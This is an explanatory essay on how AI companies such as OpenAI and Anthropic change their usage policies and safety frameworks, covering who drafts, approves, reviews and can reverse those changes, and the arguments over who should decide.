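# How AI companies decide to change their safety policies, and who must be consulted

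## What a safety stance is and who can change it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), decide what those models may help people do, which risks to accept, and what safeguards a model needs before customers can use it. A company's settled position on these matters is its safety stance. It covers small questions, such as whether a chatbot will write an erotic story, and large ones, such as whether to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Laws in California and the European Union now constrain parts of it, but the companies write most of it themselves and revise it often. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021.

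Who can make such a revision depends a good deal on which document contains the rule.

### Where companies write their rules

The rules that most users encounter are in a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with a company's products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, forbids weapons development, election disinformation and sexually explicit content, and it generally requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations in areas such as medicine, credit and hiring. Anthropic's Safeguards Team watches for violations, and the company may warn, limit or cut off a user who commits one. "Product policy" is the usual name for these rules, their enforcement and the team that writes them.

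Other documents deal with the model's own conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). For example, the model should refuse to help with a bomb however the user asks, but should generally agree to insult a user who wants that for fun. Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training and that it includes some absolute bans, such as one on help with bioweapons.

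A company that removes a subject from its list of forbidden uses has changed little if it still trains the model to refuse requests about that subject. A policy's wording and the model's behaviour can also change at different times. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months in the future, and training may lag behind the document.

A safety framework is a published document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group METR. OpenAI also wrote a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the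 EU.

Frameworks set general thresholds, which someone must then apply to each model. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, which required stronger safeguards. A decision like this can change what the public gets even if the framework's text stays the same. The company also makes choices at stages other than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, for use by its own staff and for release.

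Large customers may also negotiate their own terms. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War for classified work, under a contract that limits their use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) records that the two parties added stricter wording on domestic surveillance days later. A company can rewrite its usage policy alone, but it normally needs the customer's signature to amend a contract. A contract may also be looser than the public policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions. When OpenAI tightened its usage policies in November 2026, it said that existing agreements would continue to apply, including any express permissions in them (*November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026). Readers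 of the public policy therefore cannot be sure which rules bind the largest customers.

### The people and bodies involved

Inside a company, the product policy team drafts the everyday rules. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards. The role of OpenAI's head of preparedness includes developing threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), running evaluations and setting risk thresholds, according to a job listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025). Lawyers advise, and sometimes they also manage changes to a policy. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department runs the process for updating the document and decides which updates it needs. The chief executive settles disputes between these groups or delegates that task.

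The board of directors oversees the chief executive and may delegate safety questions to a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Anthropic also has an unusual body outside management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which helps choose directors.

Outside advisers range from a single expert to a large panel. In December 2025 OpenAI planned a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the company's pilot studies on the Model Spec with around 1,000 members of the public. Regulators have legal power over some policies. The California law SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but companies mostly decide the content of ordinary usage policies themselves.

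### Five levels of involvement

Reports about these decisions often use loose phrases: the safety team "was involved", the board "had oversight". Five levels are worth keeping apart.

- Told afterwards: the person learns of the decision once others have made it.
- Consulted: the decision-maker asks for the person's view beforehand and remains free to ignore it.
- Able to escalate: the person can take an objection past the decision-maker to someone more senior.
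- Must approve: the decision cannot take effect until the person agrees.
- Can reverse: the person can halt or undo a decision that others have already made.

A decision that needs the board's approval stalls while the board is silent, but one that the board can only reverse goes ahead, and the board has to notice it, disagree and act to undo it.

The same body can be at different levels for different decisions. Under the RSP, Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy) approve a report and then tell the LTBT their decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway, the trust and the board must both approve the report. The trust has only a right to be consulted on changes to the RSP itself.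 Anthropic can also move a body from one level to another. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish, and can choose who receives the report. This channel is for breaches, so it doesn't cover objections to a proposed change to the policy.

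Saying that a safety team "was consulted" is different from saying that it "had to agree", because different facts would disprove each claim. A company can truthfully say it consulted its safety team if someone asked for the team's view, even if the whole team objected and the company made the change anyway. The claim that the team had to agree is false if even one change took effect over its objection.

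OpenAI apparently did a fair amount of consultation on its rules for military and police customers, but it does not claim that the people it consulted had to agree. While drafting the rules, the company sought independent judgement from David Kris, a national security expert, and held listening sessions with staff, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI promises less for later changes, undertaking in the principles themselves only to tell staff about them.

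The SSC's "oversight" role is harder to define. Under the Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC "provides oversight", which could mean anything from receiving a memo to stopping a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee has the power to halt releases. It cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". The coalition treats these requests as uses of the committee's authority, and it may well be right. But as long as management grants such requests, outsiders can't tell whether it has to.

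### An invented example

Suppose a company has banned its chatbot from discussing how dangerous microbes spread from person to person. Nurses and biology students keep complaining, and the company now wants to allow the subject for adults. The table gives a plausible division of roles, which depends on where the company wrote the ban.

| Role | Bar in the usage policy | Bar in the safety framework |
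|---|---|---|
| Drafts the change | Product policy team | Safety team, with the chief executive |
| Advises | Safety team, legal | Legal, outside trust, outside experts |
| Decides | Chief executive, or a product head acting for them | Board |
| Can reverse it | Chief executive; the board, if it steps in | Board |
| Is told | Customers | The public and, where the law requires it, a regulator |

The right-hand column is loosely based on Anthropic, whose board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the trust. The left-hand column involves more guesswork, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its usage policy who approves changes to it.

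Suppose the safety team thinks the change is dangerous. If the bar is in the usage policy, the team can only advise the chief executive, who may also be considering the complaints and the sales figures, and who can go ahead anyway. If the bar is in the framework, the team's objection can reach the directors, whose agreement the company needs, and the change fails if they share the worry. Only the board has to agree, so it could approve the change even if the trust objected in writing.

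The company might also have written the ban into both the usage policy and the framework. Deleting it from the usage policy would then change little, since the framework would still require the filter that blocks the answers.

### Most everyday rules are outside the frameworks

The microbe example has a right-hand column only because microbes can be used as weapons. A rule about sex, recreational drugs or suicide would very probably have appeared only in the usage policy or the model's behaviour document.

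Safety frameworks deal with severe risks by design. Anthropic limits the RSP to catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework measures severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bad advice to many distressed people in separate conversations does not obviously meet that test, although the definition leaves some room for other severe harms. Companies most often include biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. There are exceptions, such as the Canadian developer Cohere, whose framework includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

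The rules for amending a framework apply only to that framework. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the RSP, but nothing in the RSP indicates that the board also approves changes to what Claude may discuss. In August 2025 the company loosened its blanket limits on political uses after users complained that these blocked policy research and civic education. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* gives the reasons for the change, and the RSP's amendment procedure did not apply to it. Anthropic commits to revising the Usage Policy as technology and risks evolve, and it emails customers when it does. Both companies may well have strict internal procedures for these changes, but their policies do not include them.

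OpenAI is somewhat more open about how it changes the Model Spec. It says that any employee can propose a change and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. It does not name these stakeholders or say whether any of them, including the safety staff, could block a change alone.

The two kinds of document overlap slightly. Anthropic's RSP commits the company to maintaining filters against chemical and biological weapons, so if it stopped enforcing that part of its Usage Policy, it would also break the RSP. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the RSP, so a contract that relaxed the ban on sexual content would raise no issue.

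### What outsiders can learn

Suppose the company in the example makes its change, and an outsider wants to know whether the safety team agreed. The published rules give the team's formal role, if they mention the team at all, and they can become outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Studies that score many companies' frameworks help show whether this company's rules are unusually weak, but the researchers mostly grade published text, so a high score is poor evidence of what happened in the meeting. The law sets out what the company had to publish or report, but a company can comply with all of it while ignoring its safety team.

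Comparing a policy's old and new wording provides good evidence of what changed, including anything the company left out of its announcement, but it seldom reveals who objected. To learn that, outsiders need journalists' case reports, court testimony or accounts from staff. A good case report can establish the order of events, for instance that the team sent a warning a week before launch, though it may depend on a few unnamed people. Staff accounts come from the people closest to the decision, but I suspect they come disproportionately from those who lost the argument, since an employee whose advice the company took has less reason to talk to a reporter.

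Whether the safety team should have had a veto depends on arguments about expertise, accountability and commercial pressure, so even a complete record of the meeting would not settle it.

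## Arguments about who should decide and who should be consulted

People who argue about who should control an AI company's safety policies mostly defend one of four positions. Some would let the chief executive decide, and some would require approval from a board committee or trust. Others would require the company to consult its own safety and policy staff, or people outside the company. These positions can be combined, since a chief executive can consult both staff and outsiders and still decide alone. The sharpest disagreement is therefore about whether anyone else should be able to stop a change.

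### Leaving it to the chief executive

A safety policy usually involves trade-offs between competing goals, and the chief executive is the one person whose job covers all of them. The safety team knows the dangers and the sales team knows what customers want, but neither has to weigh the two. Executives also work at the company full-time and can act quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a board that met quarterly would meet about once per release.

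Accountability is perhaps the better argument for making one person responsible for the decision. When an executive, a committee and two advisory groups have all signed a decision, each can blame the others. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises companies against splitting responsibility for AI risk between executives for this reason, and quotes a complaint about layered oversight in other industries: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". For a similar reason, British banking regulators made named senior managers personally answerable in 2016 for the parts of a bank they run.

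OpenAI's staff made a blunter case against outside control in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, report that nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Altman returned within five days.

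But the chief executive is also under the most pressure to approve a release. Holding back a model can be extremely costly, and Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people involved therefore have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. They can do so without being dishonest. Defenders of letting the chief executive decide can reply that an executive who releases something harmful also faces lawsuits, lost customers and possibly dismissal. That is convincing for harms that appear quickly and are easy to trace, such as a chatbot insulting customers, but much less so for a small chance of catastrophe, because the catastrophe usually will not happen and the executive who took the chance will look decisive.

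*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies and concludes that chief executives mostly keep substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

### Requiring a board committee or trust to approve

Supporters of board approval cite the same commercial pressure. They argue that if it distorts the judgement of honest managers, hiring better managers won't fix the problem, so the final say should belong to people whose pay and standing don't depend on the next launch. Requiring approval also forces management to explain its reasons before it acts.

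Fan and Nguyen, who are American law professors, want states to write a version of this into their corporate law by requiring AI startups to have a board-level AI Safety Committee. It would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of companies listed on US stock exchanges. The committee would keep up with the risks through in-house and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a way to hold management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but they think the dangers justify it. They also cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in May 2024 as a sign that the company's unusual structure, a nonprofit controlling a business, was not working.

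The proposed committee has less power than its name suggests. It reviews and recommends, but none of its listed duties would let three directors block a change to a safety policy. A company could comply with such a law and still loosen its policy over the committee's objection if the rest of the board agreed.

The rest of the board might well go along. In a typical venture-backed startup, as Fan and Nguyen explain, investors take board seats and often control the board, so the directors may feel the same pressure as management. This is a reason to insist on independent directors, or on a trust whose members own no shares. The harder problem is that independent directors tend to know less about the company. They work part-time and rely on executives, who, Schuett warns, may say what they think the board wants to hear. Such a board can have a veto without knowing when to use it. The usual proposal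 is to give directors their own source of information inside the company.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not maintain the decision once staff and investors turned against them.

### Hearing the staff who know the risks

The case for involving safety and product policy staff rests partly on what they learn from running tests, reading abuse reports and seeing how users get round the rules. They also have to carry the policy out. Suppose the company that wants to let its chatbot discuss the spread of microbes limits the subject to adults. Its policy staff may know that it has no reliable way to check anyone's age, and the company would learn this from a short conversation with them before the launch.

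The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that companies put different managers in charge of development and testing, so that the testers can correct the developers. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a well-substantiated danger to the public.

However, safety staff have their own bias. Their job is to find dangers, so they get blamed for those they miss but lose little when the company withholds something useful. Employees in general do not lean towards caution. Those who signed the OpenAI letter rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety, so if a company polled its whole workforce, the majority might favour moving quickly.

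These are good reasons to deny staff a veto, but they hardly count against listening to staff. Supporters of consultation can accept all of these reasons and still ask that the decision-maker hear objections before deciding. A right to escalate objections would protect staff more, provided that the person who receives them doesn't report to the same chief executive.

### Hearing outsiders who bear the harm

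When an AI company loosens a safety rule, it collects the resulting revenue, while much of the harm falls on other people. Those people have a claim to be heard even if they know nothing about AI. Outside experts have a claim because they may know things the company doesn't, and regulators have one because they answer to the public.

These groups are easy to confuse, but they may want opposite things. In the microbe example, the nurses and students who use the chatbot want the looser rule, while the people who might catch an engineered disease may never have used it. A company that consulted only its users would hear from those who gain from the looser rule. With a rule about suicide, the user may be the person at risk. Who bears the harm depends on the rule, and a company that can choose whom it consults has some control over the answer it gets.

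Confidentiality is the most serious practical objection. Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive material, and that an audit captures only one moment. Some details are also dangerous to publish, since a precise account of what a filter blocks would help people evade it. Controlling access could partly address these concerns. Gomez and colleagues list ways to manage auditors' access to sensitive information, including tiers of access, clean rooms and time limits, and outside reviewers could work under similar terms. This could work for a dozen experts, but not for the general public. A company can still ask the public, without revealing secrets, how much risk it would accept in return for which benefits.

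### Ideas borrowed from banks

Other industries have faced the same problem of directors who depend on managers for information. Many use the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk and spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% said their organisation followed it.

The microbe example shows how the model would work at an AI company:

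1. The product or research manager who wants the change owns the risk. That manager has to identify what could go wrong, reduce it and report on it.
2. Risk, legal and compliance staff help with the assessment, and they also monitor and challenge it.
3. Internal auditors, who took no part in the earlier work, check whether the assessment and the challenge were any good. They report to the board.

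The model sets out who does which work and who reports to whom. It doesn't give the risk staff or the auditors a veto, so a company can follow it and still leave the decision to the chief executive.

Schuett says that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do the supporting and challenging work, but that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He suggests that companies should generally avoid giving them this role. A team that drafts a rule is also badly placed to criticize it independently.

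In Schuett's version of the model, the chief risk officer, the senior executive in charge of risk management, reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting to the committee matters most when the two executives disagree. The chief executive can still overrule the risk officer, but the risk officer can tell the directors about it. How freely the risk officer speaks will depend on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them.

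Internal audit here means a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Its head tells the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI company could ask why the safety team ran some tests and not others. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is following its safety framework. Because the auditors don't work for management, whistleblowers could go to them too. In 2023, some of OpenAI's directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Internal audit is meant to get such information to the board, though Schuett does not claim that it would have changed the outcome.

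Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, the surrounding technical systems and governance. A governance audit would examine who holds which decision rights, how objections reach senior decision-makers and what controls exist on overrides, so it is the most relevant to changes in a safety stance. They rate it the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, and expect its findings to stay valid longest because governance structures seldom change. That expectation looks optimistic for AI companies, given that Anthropic changed its trust's powers in April 2026.

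It is uncertain how well these arrangements work. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better, but much of it is about fraud and financial controls. In one study of multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units did, but their perceptions may not be accurate. Critics of the model say that risk staff may not realise they see only what product staff choose to show them, and that auditors tend to arrive late and side with management. These seem to be faults of particular companies more than of the model, but an AI company could easily have the same faults.

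### What experts told two surveys

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find out what experts want, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 92 people invited from AI labs, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could skip 20 of the statements, so the number of answers varies.

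| Labs should... | Agreed | Didn't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 0% | 51 |
| have at least two people make critical decisions | 84.2% | 7.9% | 38 |
| have a board risk committee | 81.1% | 10.8% | 37 |
| have a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 10.5% | 38 |
| notify a state body before releasing a powerful model | 72.5% | 5.9% | 51 |
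| notify people whom a model will harm before releasing it | 55.6% | 22.2% | 36 |

These figures are a weaker endorsement than they look, because the average statement on the list won 85.2% agreement, slightly more than the board committee or the risk officer did. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. They also acknowledge that their invitations probably favoured people they already knew, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

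Lab staff were more supportive than academics of a board committee and less supportive of internal audit, which is more intrusive. However, the groups were small, and no difference on any individual statement was statistically significant.

The survey did not include a question about who should control a safety policy. Its statement on board committees was about overseeing risk management, so a respondent could agree with it and still oppose any veto. Respondents also added some practices that went further, such as an independent board with technical expertise and a mandate to put society's benefit above profit. Another was controls to stop any one person or group from releasing a system that the company's own governance process had found potentially harmful.

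A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 303 experts to judge 27 measures and received 76 replies, only 7.9% of them from industry. Depending on the type of risk, 59% to 79% agreed that "risk-focused governance structures" would reduce it. That phrase covered board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audit and rules requiring several people to authorise a decision, so it is unclear which of these the experts had in mind. Support ranged from 66% to 75% for protecting whistleblowers and from 62% to 87% for outside audits of models before release.

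Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. These assumptions are sensible for comparing measures in principle, but they rule out the main worry about committees and auditors, that a company will set them up and then ignore them.

### Why oversight can fail without anyone hiding anything

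Two theories from sociology describe how a company can have all the right bodies and still drift.

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time, they and their managers studied the damage, found reasons to accept it and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one. Information was lost as it passed up the hierarchy, and the officials who gave the final approval did not know that the contractor's engineers had argued the night before against launching in the cold. Vaughan argues that the division of work and the habit of summarising were enough, without anyone lying, to keep people from seeing how far they had moved from the original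 standard.

The same thing could happen over a year of policy edits at an AI company. One team narrows the definition of a dangerous request, another shortens a test to meet a launch date, and a lawyer replaces "will" with "aims to". Someone gives a reason for each edit and signs off on it. The board approves the final draft after comparing it with the previous version, but nobody compares it with the first. If structural secrecy is at work, the record should contain many small changes with sincere explanations, and senior people should be surprised when they learn the combined effect.

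John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt offices and procedures partly because regulators, investors and the public expect a serious organisation to have them. These structures earn trust whether or not they help with the work, and following them strictly can get in the way of it. So the organisation keeps the formal structure, lets daily work depart from it and avoids checking closely whether the two match. Sociologists call this decoupling. At an AI company, it would mean safety bodies that appear soon after a scandal or a new law, look much like those at rival companies and hardly ever change a decision. Staff close to the work would know that the formal structure didn't match what happened in practice.

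The difference affects which remedy would work. An auditor who compares today's policy with the original would be a good defence against structural secrecy. Under decoupling, the audit could become another public formality, and Schuett worries about companies that treat their frameworks as boxes to tick. Comparing old and new policy texts can expose an accumulation of small changes, but it has the same limit because it examines only what the company already shows the public.

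### What the record should look like if each answer is right

Each of the four answers depends on a belief about how companies behave, and that belief can be checked, even though no record can prove who ought to decide.

If chief executives make good decisions after taking advice, they should rarely overrule their safety advisers, or the overrides should turn out well. It should be clear who made each decision, and mistakes should lead to quick corrections and some consequences for that person. Overrides that cluster in the weeks before a launch would be evidence against this view, as would corrections that come only after press coverage.

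The argument for board approval implies that policies management can change alone will loosen more often, and at more convenient moments, than policies that need someone else's consent. Anthropic's board-approved safety framework and its usage policy allow this comparison within one company, though they cover different risks. The argument also implies that directors will sometimes reject changes. But an unbroken run of approvals would be hard to interpret, because managers may drop proposals they expect the board to reject.

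If staff knowledge is as valuable as its defenders think, harms that follow a launch should often match warnings staff gave beforehand, and rules written without the policy team should be harder to enforce. It is hard to count the warnings that proved wrong, though, because reporters mostly hear about the ones that proved right, even if those are a small minority.

Outsiders should raise harms that nobody inside the company had thought of, and the final policy should differ from the draft they saw. When a company consults widely and then publishes its draft unchanged, the draft may have been good or the consultation may have been for show. Readers would have to see the comments the company received to tell which.

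## Anthropic's written rules for changing its safety policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in force at the start of December 2026. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, listed it as the newest version. It was the fifth version since late February, so if the company followed its rule on board approval, the board approved a new version about every five weeks between late February and July.

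### Who can amend the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

The first version of the RSP, from September 2023, also required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. It created the RSO's post too, which later versions kept, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. But the approval rule now covers less detail. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to tests that it had specified in advance. The company dropped that approach in October 2024, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Version 3.0 removed the commitment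 to pause development when safeguards were not ready, and put many of Anthropic's goals for safety work in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must share the Roadmap with the board and the trust, but the RSP doesn't require either to approve changes to it.

Someone therefore has to judge whether a given change amends the policy. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well models act on their own. It had not amended the policy, although on one reading the policy required it to. The company believed the new test was better, and it may well have been, but the directors can't approve a change that staff don't recognise as an amendment. Under version 3.4, the RSO makes that judgement.

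The changelog lists the changes that took effect, usually with reasons. It doesn't record what the trust said when the board consulted it, or any proposals the board rejected. Outsiders can't tell whether the trust objected to any of the five versions in 2026.

Some readers, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, think that a policy the company can rewrite isn't much of a commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic can change the contents of version 3.0 at any time, so the whole arrangement depends on trust in the company. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving personal views, agrees that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and adds that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky says people found it easy to read the policy as more binding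 than it was. On either account, the amendment rule can slow a change and make it public, but it can't prevent one that management and the board both want.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic applies the policy mainly through its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each one describes what the company's models can do, what safeguards it has in place and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The procedure has four steps:

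1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks other staff for criticism, especially of weak methods and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report along with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what should happen to the models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

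The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The RSO is a member of staff, so an RSO who refused to approve a report would presumably be defying their own boss.

The fourth step is useful because the directors get the staff's criticisms as well as management's conclusions, so they can see where the company's own experts had doubts. But they receive this material only after management has decided, so a director who found a serious flaw would have to persuade management to reconsider.

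Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The four steps apply to Risk Reports, and the policy sets out no equivalent for these shorter analyses. However, the next Risk Report must discuss whether decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

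### When the board and the trust must both agree

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon, and that its filters stop most but not all dangerous requests. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) conclude that the remaining risk is low, they can approve the report themselves.

Suppose instead that they think the risk is high, but two rivals already sell equally capable models with weaker filters. They might argue that withholding Anthropic's model would protect hardly anyone. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

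In such a case, Anthropic must also describe in the report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how much the comparison affected its assessment. It must state any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

This argument warrants more suspicion than others because every developer can make it about the rest. Each could be right that its own contribution is small while the total risk keeps growing.

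This is the trust's strongest power over a decision to proceed, and Mowshowitz counts the veto points in version 3.0 among the few commitments that seem to matter most. But the extra approvals are required only if management judges that the industry-wide risk is high and that the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the comparison with rivals. The policy gives nobody outside management a role in that judgment. An executive who wants to release the model therefore has a reason to judge the risk low, since that avoids the need for anyone else's consent.

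### Who may read and check the reports

Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, publicly or in private. Anthropic only has to consult the board on the choice of reviewer, which is the reverse of the two bodies' roles when the company amends the RSP. The company must also brief the trust regularly on matters such as model training, test results and safeguards.

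According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz thought the trust should request one next time at the latest.

Without such a request, the policy requires outside review only if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The second is that the public version of the report omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare that the second condition holds.

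Anyone who does a compulsory review must have experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers may publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information. However, the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision by the time reviewers get the report, which Anthropic sends within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust begin theirs.

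Anthropic had promised to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. In July 2026, version 3.4 of the policy reduced this guarantee to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew.

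That is a reasonable concern, since a leak could help someone steal a model or get round its safeguards. But the policy also relies on employees to notice when the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted one. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200, or whether they must include people outside the teams that wrote the report. Readers from across the company would be a much better check than a group picked by the report's sponsors. The same update did make redactions more visible to the public, because Anthropic must now disclose that each one exists.

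### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the RSP can complain to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct the problem if the complaint is sound, and keep a record.

The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. It must hear promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" tell the public in such a case but does not have to. The reporting clause gives the trust no role.

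Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation when they make a report. It will not use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 it revised its internal policy on these matters and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help an employee who sees an odd test result but does not know whether it breaks a rule and is reluctant to accuse a colleague.

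About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. Suppose the experts drafted a report, staff criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the criticism before approving the report. Anthropic would pass this part of the review even if the criticism was correct and they ignored it.

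Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy gives examples of what a procedural check finds. The company completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed margin with more general requirements. These changes may have been sensible corrections to a policy that required things nobody could measure well, but they also show that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

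### How strong a check is the trust?

The trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. The trustees are meant to be independent, to have no financial interest in the company, and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

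The founders have a separate source of control through a company they own. That company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

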